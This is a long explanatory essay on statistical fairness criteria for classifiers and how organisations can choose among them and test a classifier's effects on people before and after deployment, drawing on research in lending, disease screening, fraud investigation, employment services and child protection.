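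Requiring calibration often changes little, because models are often close to calibrated without the requirement. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict incomes from census data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness constraint, and it was close to calibrated for both sexes and the three largest racial groups. Calibration also doesn't show how many qualified people a threshold excludes. It is more useful as a check. If a score is badly calibrated for one group, the organisation is misjudging that group and should find out why.

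Minimising worst-group error does not pursue equality for its own sake, but the group with the most errors need not be a disadvantaged one. If wealthy business owners have irregular incomes, they may be the hardest borrowers to predict, and a minimax lender would then prioritise accuracy for them over accuracy for everyone else. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone defend the narrower principle that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for disadvantaged groups and could be improved without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged ones. This principle would not give the business owners priority, but whoever applies it must still decide which compromises are unreasonable.

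### Does fairness require any of these criteria?

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a perfectly fair predictor can violate nearly all statistical criteria of fairness. In the example, each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor predicts heads if the labeled chance is above 50%.

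| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with 40% |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Error rate | 20% | 40% |

The predictor ignores the rooms and makes the best possible use of the labels, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet it violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, equal error rate and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. The gaps arise because room A has clearer cases. Only calibration survives, which leads Hedden to conclude that it may be the one statistical criterion that fairness requires. (The predictor also minimises worst-group error, since nobody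 could do better in either room.)

Hedden's conclusion still allows that unequal error rates could be evidence of unfairness. Hedden also agrees that rooms differ from races, which have a history of oppression and affect how people live. But one fair case that breaks a rule is enough to show that fairness does not always require it.

Critics dispute both halves of the argument. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply by Viganò and colleagues, who think that morally different kinds of prediction need different constraints. The label on a person's coin describes that coin, whereas a credit score mostly describes how other, similar people behaved. A criterion that is unnecessary for coins may therefore still matter for borrowers. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that even calibration is required, because we don't think that a lack of it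 entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose 50 people in each of two groups, A and B, have a score of 60%, and 30 in each repay, so the score is calibrated by group. Suppose also that half of the 50 people in each group are renters, of whom 40% repay, and half are homeowners, of whom 80% do. A renter in group B with this score then belongs to one group in which 60% repay and another in which 40% do. Everyone belongs to many groups, and calibration in one of them doesn't determine which group's repayment rate applies to a given person. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because with any other predictor one could define a group made up of the people it gets wrong.

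Hu's argument weakens the claim that calibration guarantees fair treatment of individuals. It weakens a bank's practical reasons for checking calibration by race and sex less, since people have long discriminated on those grounds. It also suggests checking calibration for more than one or two groups.

Hellman objects that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to act. In one of Hellman's invented examples, a parole tool's high-risk label is right about three-quarters of the time for both Greens and Blues. Among 100 Greens, it wrongly labels 20 high-risk and misses 6 who reoffend, compared with 5 and 22 among 100 Blues. The tool seems to treat wrongly detaining a Green as less serious than wrongly detaining a Blue.

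Hellman regards a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in itself. This caution is justified because different base rates alone can produce such a difference. The lender from the earlier sections makes 8 false positives and 12 false negatives in group A, and 14 and 6 in group B, even though it treats people with the same outcome alike.

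Hedden and Hellman disagree less than they seem to. Hedden mainly judges predictions, and says that organisations may respond to an unjust outcome by changing how they act on those predictions, for instance by using different thresholds for different groups. Hellman judges what people do with the predictions. Someone could accept both arguments by keeping the scores as accurate as possible and addressing fairness when choosing thresholds. An organisation that deploys a classifier has to do both, so showing that its scores are calibrated is not a sufficient defence.

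### Can a published guide make the choice?

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) introduced a free toolkit for auditing models and noted that there was no consensus on which fairness metric to use. The associated fairness tree leads users from questions about their decision to a metric. Ghani and colleagues teach the tree alongside a worksheet on which users record whether the action helps or harms people who need it and people who don't. Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* tells teams to list the groups and harms at stake before they use a tree.

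Singapore's AI Verify adapts the Aequitas tree into three questions. Users of the AI Verify Foundation's guide first say whether they care most about equal representation, wrong predictions or correct predictions. They then say which people's treatment concerns them more, for example qualified people who miss an opportunity or unqualified people who receive one. Finally, they say whether the decision depends heavily on the model. In the guide's example, an employer cares most about correct predictions and about offering jobs to qualified candidates, and a person reviews the model's output. For these answers, the tree recommends equal true positive rates.

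The answer to the last question determines whether to divide by the number of people with the outcome or by the number the model selects. An employer that removed the human reviewer would presumably have to compare predictive values instead. With the lender's figures, the model would pass with a reviewer (80% in both groups) and fail without one (86% and 63%), although it would treat every applicant the same way in both cases.

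The guide also swaps two definitions. It defines the false negative rate as the share of actual negatives that are wrongly predicted, which is the false positive rate, and vice versa. A team that followed these definitions would equalise the wrong error rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar mistake by dividing false positives by everyone predicted positive. Anyone who uses a published metric should write out its numerator and denominator first.

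AI Verify's three questions do not cover whether the records are reliable, why base rates differ or what happens to people afterwards. Fairlearn's guide addresses the records and warns that equal opportunity and equalized odds may mean little if past bias has affected the labels. The Aequitas worksheet would show that a loan harms someone who defaults, but it records only whether each outcome is good or bad. It therefore cannot show whether a group's extra defaults do more harm than its extra repaid loans do good, or whether people will stop applying.

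This omission matters because two banks could give identical answers to every question in a tree and still need different policies. In the model of credit scores, demographic parity can help a group that makes up half of a bank's applicants but harm the same group if it makes up a twentieth. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues more generally that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of decision-makers, and that researchers should study how automated decisions change people's welfare. The criticism fits predictive parity better than demographic parity, but the recommendation applies to both.

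The published materials for the two trees report no trial of whether people fare better when an organisation follows the trees' advice. In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, Cheng asks users of a pilot version for feedback. Users who cannot answer a question follow both branches and choose the definition they prefer. The feedback may improve the tree, but it tests whether users like the advice rather than whether the advice is good. An easy first test would be to give several teams the same case and see whether they arrive at the same metric. Ghani and colleagues call their tree a starting point for a conversation between experts, policy makers and the people affected.

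### Which criteria do people prefer?

Surveys do not point to a single criterion. In 2020 Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked 502 online workers to compare pairs of imperfect models for granting bail. Each model equalised one measure between racial groups and left another unequal. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but no preference was overwhelming, and each side of every trade-off had a substantial number of strong supporters.

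Srivastava, Heidari and Krause reported a different result in 2019. They gave online participants a series of choices between models and worked out which criterion best matched each person's answers. Demographic parity fitted best for predicting both crime and skin cancer, even when the researchers explained the alternatives. The skin cancer result is a reason for caution, because if one group has more cancer, equal rates of diagnosis mean missed cases or false alarms, which few participants would want for themselves. Participants may have been reacting to the gap that was easiest to see.

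In a third study from 2019, Saxena and colleagues asked people how to divide loan money between two applicants with different repayment rates. Participants tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to those rates. The study was about individuals rather than groups, but it suggests many people want something between equal shares and giving everything to the safer borrower.

Most of these participants had no personal stake in the decisions, so the results are weak evidence of what defendants, patients or borrowers want. An organisation would learn more by showing its own applicants, in numbers of people, what each criterion would change.

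### Lending, screening and fraud

For three common decisions, the questions above lead to different starting points:

| | Consumer lending | Disease screening | Fraud investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is selection a benefit? | Yes for people who repay, often no for people who default | Yes for people who are ill | No |
| Main doubt about the records | Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid | Some groups' illnesses may go undiagnosed | Only people who were investigated can be found out |
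| Are places fixed? | Usually not | Depends on staff and equipment | Usually, by the number of investigators |
| Criterion to start from | Equal opportunity, with a check on defaults | A minimum true positive rate for every group | Equal false positive rates |

In lending, Barocas and colleagues compared several rules using the 2003 credit scores of about 174,000 Americans, assuming that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. Under the most profitable thresholds, the lender accepted creditworthy Asian applicants at twice the rate of creditworthy Black applicants. But when acceptance rates were equal across groups, the false positive rate, meaning the share of applicants who would default that received a loan, was more than three times as high for Black applicants as for Asian applicants.

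Equal opportunity is a better place to start because it counts only loans that people can repay. The bank should also track defaults. If the lender from the earlier sections lent to more people in B, each additional good loan would come with about nine defaults, so it would be hard to argue that the extra lending helps the group. In less extreme cases, someone has to decide how many defaults are acceptable for each additional good loan, because that number can't be derived from any of the fairness criteria.

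There is a strong case against demographic parity in disease screening, because people with different risks need different amounts of care. If false alarms do little harm, as with a blood test for diabetes, the hospital should choose a criterion based on missed cases. Requiring a minimum true positive rate for every group is better than requiring equal rates, because the hospital cannot meet a minimum by detecting fewer cases in the better-served group. If treatment has serious side effects, the hospital should also limit false positives in each group.

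Suppose a hospital could raise the share of cancers it finds in group B from 75% to 85%, but would perform 20 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile is a value judgement, which patients are better placed to make than engineers. Medical records can also understate how common a disease is. Weerts and colleagues describe a disease that more often lacks symptoms in one group, so doctors underestimate its prevalence there. Under demographic parity, doctors would treat more people in that group without knowing which ones need it. A better test would help, as would testing a random sample from each group regardless of score.

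A fraud investigation burdens the people it selects, and the innocent people among them have the strongest complaint. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged. When fraud is rare, this is nearly the same as equalising false positive rates, because almost everyone in each group is innocent. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 people in each group, and 30 people in A and 60 in B are committing fraud. If the agency wrongly flags 5% of the innocent people in each group, that is about 49 people in A and 47 in B.

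Only predictive parity would change the result. In this example, 76% of the flags in A are wrong, compared with 61% in B. To make these figures equal while catching the same cheats, the agency would have to flag twice as many innocent people in B or half as many in A. Either way, an innocent person in B would be about twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in A, because more of B's other members cheat. That is hard to justify to the innocent person in B, so predictive parity is a poor choice here. That leaves the question of how many innocent people an agency may investigate for each case of fraud it finds. If the answer is very few, it may have to stop using the classifier.

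### When should an organisation leave the classifier unconstrained?

An organisation can measure every fairness criterion without imposing any of them. This makes sense when it can directly remove the cause of a gap between groups, or when every available constraint would hurt the people it is meant to help.

Sometimes the unfairness comes from the data. Hellman argues that the most promising way to make an algorithm fairer is to make it more accurate, which may mean letting it use race to learn which facts are predictive for each group. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones. A model that cannot tell the groups apart would count unstable housing equally against both.

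In other cases the target variable is mismeasured. Weerts and colleagues give the example of bank clerks who are more lenient about repayment deadlines for men, so the records show more late payments by women. The bank could adjust its thresholds to compensate, but it would do better to record the date each payment arrived and apply one definition of "late" to everyone.

Changing the service can reduce the harm from mistakes that any model will make. A welfare office can keep paying people while it investigates them. A bank can offer a smaller first loan, so that a default does less damage. Hedden makes a similar argument about rush-hour driving charges in cities. These charges fall hardest on poorer drivers, but a city doesn't have to abandon them or add complicated exemptions if the government can cut income tax for low earners instead.

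An organisation that declines to constrain its classifier because the real problem lies elsewhere should be able to name who will fix that problem, with what money and by when. A bank cannot cut income tax, and a hospital cannot put shops with healthy food in every neighbourhood, so the problem may never be fixed. Without such a plan, even an imperfect constraint may be better for the people affected than waiting.

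## How can the effects on people be tested before deployment?

An organisation can learn a lot about a classifier's effects from records and calculations, which harm nobody. Other effects appear only when it acts on real cases, so testing should end with a small trial on real people. The work can follow eight steps:

1. Name everyone the decision affects, including the people it refuses, and the later outcome that matters to them, such as being free of unpaid debt in two years.
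2. Estimate how many people in each group would succeed at each score if selected.
3. Write down how success, failure and refusal each change a person's outcome.
4. Compare the candidate rules on one sheet, along with the unconstrained rule and current practice.
5. Vary the assumptions and see whether a different rule comes out best.
6. Run the preferred rule silently, which means recording its decisions on new cases without acting on them.
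7. Run a small pilot that the organisation can reverse, with stopping rules fixed in advance.
8. Keep measuring after launch.

The people in step 1 are those the classifier will be used on, and they may differ from the people in the training data. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) calls this the bare minimum for a fairness measurement.

### What would have happened to refused applicants?

Step 2 is difficult because a lender sees repayment only for the people it accepted. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how large it can be with figures from LendingClub, an American online lender. In 2012 LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. About 16% of the loans ended in default. The default rate across all applications would have been 2% if every rejected applicant had repaid, and 89% if none had. LendingClub also made no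 loans to applicants with credit scores below 660, who submitted 46% of the applications, so its records contain no similar borrowers to learn from.

The missing outcomes make equal opportunity hard to measure, though, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, they don't affect demographic parity. Suppose the lender from the first section has thousands of applicants in the same proportions. It knows that 48 of every 56 borrowers in A repay, and 24 of every 38 in B, but not how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Its true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but the lender can only tell that the rate is between 52% and 100% in A and between 28% and 100% in B.

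The lender could train a model on its borrowers and use it to fill in the missing outcomes, a method the credit industry calls reject inference. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this method in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. Loan officers may have refused some people for reasons that the data do not record, and the model would then underestimate their risk.

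A more reliable method is to lend to a random sample of the people the lender would normally refuse. With 100 such loans in each group, the lender could narrow its estimate of the true positive rate to about 75–85% in A and 71–91% in B. But about 163 of the 200 borrowers would default, so the lender should keep these loans small and absorb the losses itself. If even small loans would do too much harm, it should report the full range of possible rates rather than a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much researchers can learn about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when these outcomes are missing.

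### How many people does a test need?

Even with complete records, a rate measured on a small group is imprecise. The margin of error for a rate p measured on n people is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 20%, the margin is about 8 percentage points with 100 people, and reducing it to about 2 points takes 1,600 people.

Estimating a true positive rate takes even more applicants, because only those who would repay count towards it. If 30% of a group would repay, the lender needs about 5,300 applicants with known outcomes to get 1,600 repayers.

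Small samples also make it easy to miss a gap. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 20% of qualified people in one group and 30% in another, and the organisation tests it on 100 qualified people from each. A standard significance test would miss the gap nearly two-thirds of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the organisation also reports the margin of error. For a small group, it may have to combine several years of records.

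### Does training deliver the criterion?

A model trained with a fairness constraint may not satisfy the fairness criterion, because many training methods replace the criterion with a smoother condition, called a relaxation. They do this because training algorithms improve a model through small adjustments, and most small adjustments don't change a selection rate, which changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold. One common relaxation compares the groups' average scores instead of the shares above the threshold.

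Suppose a model selects everyone with a score above zero. Four people in group A score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group B score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Each group's average score is zero, so the model satisfies the relaxed constraint, but it selects 75% of A and 25% of B.

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that several popular relaxations can fail in this way. In a test on the Adult income data, tightening the relaxed constraint did not affect the real gap in selection rates when the model was complex. Such a model can satisfy the relaxation by giving a few people extreme scores, which hardly changes who gets selected. Lohaus and colleagues proposed retraining the model with different weights on the relaxed constraint until the measured gap is close to zero. Whatever method a team uses, it should calculate the criterion itself on people whose records it did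 not use in training.

### Comparing the rules on one sheet

The lending group with five score bands gives an example of the comparison in steps 3 to 5. Suppose group A makes up 95% of applicants, so the bank approves 80% of A under every rule below. The sheet shows what would happen to 100 applicants from group B. As before, the bank earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default, and repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points. The last two columns give B's average score change if a default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points and by 75 points, respectively.

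| Rule | Loans | Repaid | Defaults | Refused, but would have repaid | Bank's profit on B | Change, penalty of 150 | Change, penalty of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20 | 18 | 2 | 34 | $10 | +10.5 | +12 |
| Approve the top two bands | 40 | 32 | 8 | 20 | $0 | +12 | +18 |
| Equal opportunity | 69 | 45 | 24 | 7 | −$53 | −3 | +15 |
| Demographic parity | 80 | 48 | 32 | 4 | −$80 | −12 | +12 |

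Demographic parity lowers group B's average score by 12 points or raises it by 12, depending only on the size of the penalty. A bank that tested only one penalty could confidently report either harm or benefit.

Calculating the penalties at which the answer changes is more useful. Demographic parity lowers B's average score if the penalty is above 112.5 points, and it beats having no constraint only if the penalty is below 75. Approving the top two bands is the best rule on the sheet for any penalty between about 60 and 175 points. A bank that is confident the penalty lies in that range can choose this rule without knowing the exact figure.

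The bank should also vary its other assumptions. If people lost 50 points from a refusal and 150 from a default, approving the top two bands would still be the best of the rules compared, but its average change would be −18, against −18.4 for equal opportunity. With a gap that small, the bank should find out how refusal actually affects people before it chooses a rule.

### Predicting a policy's effect from existing data

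An organisation that already makes similar decisions may have data on how those decisions affect people. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, explain how to use such data to predict a new policy's effects before anyone adopts it. Their example is an employment service that uses a risk score to decide who gets a place on a training programme. The outcome is long-term unemployment, meaning 12 months without work after the programme starts.

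For each group, the predicted rate of long-term unemployment is a sum over every type of person and every programme:

Share of the group who are of this type × chance that the new policy gives this type the programme × rate of long-term unemployment among people of this type who took the programme

The first and third quantities come from past data. The second comes from the proposed policy.

For example, suppose 60% of unemployed women left a job recently and 40% have been out of work for longer. Training cuts the rate of long-term unemployment from 30% to 25% in the first group and from 60% to 40% in the second. The service now trains 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the overall rate of long-term unemployment is 40%. If it moved places to women who need them more, training 10% of the first group and 55% of the second, the overall rate would fall to 37.3% with the same number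 of places.

Zezulka and Genin applied the method to Swiss records from 2003. They trained their models on half of a sample of 64,296 unemployed people and simulated policies on the other half. They estimated how well each of six programmes would work for each person, and found that vocational and computer courses cut long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average. They then built three risk scores, one without a constraint and two that approximately satisfied demographic parity or equal opportunity between women and men. In the results below, the people with the highest scores choose first, and each gets the most effective programme that still has room.

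| Policy | Overall rate | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2003 | 41.4% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Existing places, no constraint | 38.6% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Existing places, demographic parity | 38.6% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 points |
| Existing places, equal opportunity | 38.6% | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Five times the places, no constraint | 34.6% | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
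| Five times the places, demographic parity | 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 points |
| Five times the places, equal opportunity | 34.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

Both constraints left a wider gap than the unconstrained score did. Women had a higher risk of long-term unemployment, so the unconstrained score gave them more of the effective places. The constraints made women's scores more like men's, which moved some of those places to men.

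According to the abstract, the constraints also undermined efforts to lower overall unemployment. The results do not support this. The constraints changed who benefited, but the overall rate differed by at most 0.1 points between the three scores in every comparison. Choosing the right programme mattered more, since the overall rate with existing places was about 1.5 points higher when the simulation assigned people to programmes at random.

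These predictions depend on strong assumptions. The data must include everything that influenced both who got a programme and who found work, but caseworkers often know things about people that they don't record. Each type of person must sometimes have received each programme. The programmes must work as well after the change as before. That is doubtful with five times as many places, because a course that helps people by putting them ahead of other applicants will help less when many more people take it.

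Zezulka and Genin did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects, so a difference of less than one point between two gaps may not be reliable. They also did not compare their predictions with the results of a real policy. They recommend that public agencies assign some places at random so that researchers can check such predictions afterwards.

### Which assumptions matter over several years?

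That method leaves out changes that build up over time, as when a default makes the next loan harder to get. Models of repeated decisions depend on more unknown quantities than a team can investigate. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation tool for finding out which ones matter most.

A developer lists the possible designs and the uncertain facts about the world, with several values for each. A simulation tool runs every combination many times with random variation and records how much a chosen gap between groups grows. It then uses a regression to estimate how much of the difference in results between combinations each input explains.

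In a lending example, She and colleagues tried 768 combinations of lending rule, bank losses and credit-score changes. They measured how far the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants grew beyond its starting level. The choice between maximising profit and equal opportunity explained 77% of the variation, while the default penalty explained just over 1% by itself. In a second example, on risk scores for opioid addiction, the type of model explained 97%. In a third, on predictive policing, the most important input was how much crime the police discovered outside the predicted hotspots.

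The default penalty matters much more on the bank's sheet because the sheet measures a different outcome. A bank can keep approval rates close together while its borrowers' scores fall. A team should therefore rank the inputs separately for each outcome it cares about.

The measure also favours rules that start with a large gap. Profit maximisation did better than equal opportunity in the lending example, but the measure counted only growth in the gap. A rule with a constant gap of 40 points would score zero, while a rule whose gap grew from 2 points to 7 would get a worse score of 5.

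The tool can save time by simulating only some of the combinations. In the lending example, simulating 135 of the 768 combinations produced almost the same ranking as simulating all of them, and took 24 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

She and colleagues say they did not check their simulations against the real world. A full check would require deploying every version of a system, including the harmful ones. Instead, they compared their lending and policing results with those of earlier models and found that the results agreed. This is weak support, because the earlier lending model uses the same credit data and similar assumptions. The tool is best used to decide what to measure in a pilot.

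### When several lenders serve the same people

All the tests so far consider one organisation at a time. But a borrower refused by one bank can try another, so what matters to the borrower is whether any lender approves the loan. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) shows that lenders can each satisfy equal opportunity while the market as a whole does not.

Suppose two lenders each accept 80% of the applicants who would repay, in both group A and group B. For group A, each lender uses its own data, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only 4% of A's repayers (20% of 20%) are refused by both lenders, so 96% get at least one offer. For group B, neither lender has enough data, so both buy the same score from another company. They refuse the same 20% of B's repayers, so only 80% get an offer.

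In general, the gap between the groups in the share of repayers who get an offer is:

√(β₁(1 − β₁)) × √(β₂(1 − β₂)) × |ρ_A − ρ_B|

Here β₁ and β₂ are the shares of repayers that the two lenders miss, and ρ is the correlation between the lenders' decisions about a group's repayers. In the example, the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 16 percentage points. The same gap appears if both lenders serve everyone in A but each person in B can apply to only one.

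A fairness adjustment can even create a gap between groups in access to loans. Suppose the first lender serves both groups and approves all of A's repayers but only 80% of B's. The second serves only B and approves every repayer. Every repayer in both groups can then get a loan from at least one lender. If the first lender satisfies equal opportunity by refusing 20% of A's repayers too, those people can't get a loan from either lender, while all of B's repayers still can.

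Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often this happens on about 890,000 LendingClub loans, comparing people with and without a mortgage. In three experiments with two lenders serving the same people, they trained both lenders' models, adjusted each for equal opportunity, and repeated this 500 times. When they trained the models on 300 loans, the adjustments widened the gap across the two lenders in more than three-quarters of runs. With 100,000 loans, the adjustments widened it in between 16% and 30% of runs, depending on the experiment.

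These figures show how often the gap grew, not by how much. In one of Gradwohl and colleagues' runs, it rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, which few borrowers would notice. A wider gap can also be harmless. In another of their invented examples, the gap opens because more of B's repayers get an offer, while A's lose nothing. Still, a lender that buys its score from the same company as its competitors should find out whether the people it refuses can borrow elsewhere. It could survey a sample of them, and a regulator with data from every lender could count directly how many can.

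### The silent run

During a silent run, the classifier processes new cases while staff carry on as before. The organisation can see how many people in each group the classifier would select and where its selections differ from current practice. Amsterdam, for example, could have used a silent run to find out, before any applicant faced an extra investigation, how many the corrected model would cause.

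Experts can then review a random sample of cases without knowing what the classifier decided. The sample should include people it would refuse as well as people it would select, since otherwise the review will miss one kind of mistake. The silent run should also last long enough to reduce the margin of error for the smallest group to a useful level.

The organisation has to run a pilot to learn how decisions change people's lives and whether staff will follow the classifier's advice, because a silent run cannot show either.

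### The pilot and its stopping rules

The clearest test assigns cases at random to the old or the new procedure and compares what happens to people afterwards. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes such an experiment as the ideal way to compare human and automated screening of job applicants, although its own analysis had to rely on past records. The organisation should also limit in advance how much harm the test can do, for example by keeping loans small.

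Before the pilot starts, the organisation should decide what result would make it stop. Suppose the bank lends to B's second band and expects 30% of borrowers to default. With the 150-point penalty, these loans lower the average score if more than a third default. The bank could stop if 43 or more of the first 100 borrowers default. If the true default rate is 30%, it would stop by mistake less than 1% of the time. If the true rate is 50%, it would stop about 93% of the time. But if the rate is 40%, which is also harmful, it would stop only about 30% of the time, so it should check again after more loans. Defaults can take many months to appear, so the bank should lend in batches and wait for results before expanding the pilot.

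The stopping rule has to apply to each group separately. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 participants that harmed a tenth of them and had no effect on the rest. A standard stopping test, applied to all participants together at the halfway point, ended the trial less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was large. The average effect is only a tenth of the harm to the harmed group, so it can easily look like chance variation.

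If the organisation knows which groups to watch, it can test each one for harm, using stricter limits to allow for the extra tests. Adam and colleagues developed a method called CLASH for cases where nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. It estimates each participant's chance of being harmed from their characteristics, then gives those with a high chance more weight in the test for whether to stop the experiment early.

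A technology company ran an experiment with 500,000 people in which a software update made the product worse mainly in one region. The early-stopping method CLASH would have stopped the experiment after 40,000 participants, compared with 60,000 for the standard test. In simulations, CLASH did not cause more false alarms, but it performed poorly with samples of about 200 people, which is a serious limitation for a small pilot.

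After a warning, Adam and colleagues suggest stopping the pilot for everyone if the harm is serious, stopping it only for the harmed group if the harm is milder, or continuing if the benefits are much larger than the harm. Stopping for one group may itself be unlawful discrimination if the group is defined by race or sex, so an organisation should take legal advice before the pilot begins.

Large websites run such experiments all the time. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn analysed thousands of them for their effect on inequality between users. They used the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality:

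Index = 1 − (average of x^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε)) / (average of x)

Here x is the amount each user has of something, such as visits or job applications, and ε (which cannot equal 1 in this formula) measures how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. If a new feature changes two users' monthly visits from 10 each to 4 and 16, the average is still 10, but with ε at 0.5 the index rises from 0 to 0.1. A decision-maker with that ε would give up to 10% of all visits to have the rest split equally.

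Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that changes with no average effect often helped some users and hurt others. LinkedIn cancelled one such feature because it increased inequality. Another, which told job seekers about new vacancies within minutes, helped poorly connected members more than well-connected ones. Every month, a team reviewed the experiments with the largest effects and often found that the designers had not intended those effects.

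The index can be calculated without labelling groups in advance, so it can help find unexpected problems. It can still miss an obvious one, such as when men make 16 visits each and women make 4, and a change reverses the two figures but leaves the index the same. An organisation that uses the index should also compare the groups' averages.

### What have real trials found?

The best evidence that an agency can measure effects on people comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of removal from home within two years. Grimon and Mills linked the cases to hospital records so that their measure of harm did not depend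 on the agency's own decisions.

Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of cases overall. Teams with the score also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm to them. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but these reductions were not statistically significant. The evidence about Black children is especially uncertain because they made up only 4% of the sample.

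The teams used their own judgement as well as the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that automatically investigating the families with the highest scores would have produced worse results. Testing the classifier alone would therefore have been a misleading guide to what happened when people used it.

Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan found that racial disparities fell after Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a trial in which a judge saw a risk score in some bail cases. The score had no significant effect on racial differences among men, but it may have widened the gap in how the judge treated men and women.

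People may also change how they use a classifier after the pilot ends. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe a study of judges in Virginia, who at first changed their sentencing in response to a risk tool and later relied on it less. The organisation should therefore record how often staff overrule the classifier in each group, as well as whom it selects. If it is safe, the organisation can also keep a small random share of cases under the old procedure. Otherwise, it could mistake the effects of a recession for those of the classifier.

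These trials tested whether giving people a score improved their decisions. None compared one fairness criterion with another, so the predictions about constraints in the Swiss study and the lending models remain unchecked. An employment service could test such predictions by randomly assigning offices to use either the unconstrained score or a constrained one, then comparing long-term unemployment among women and men a year later.
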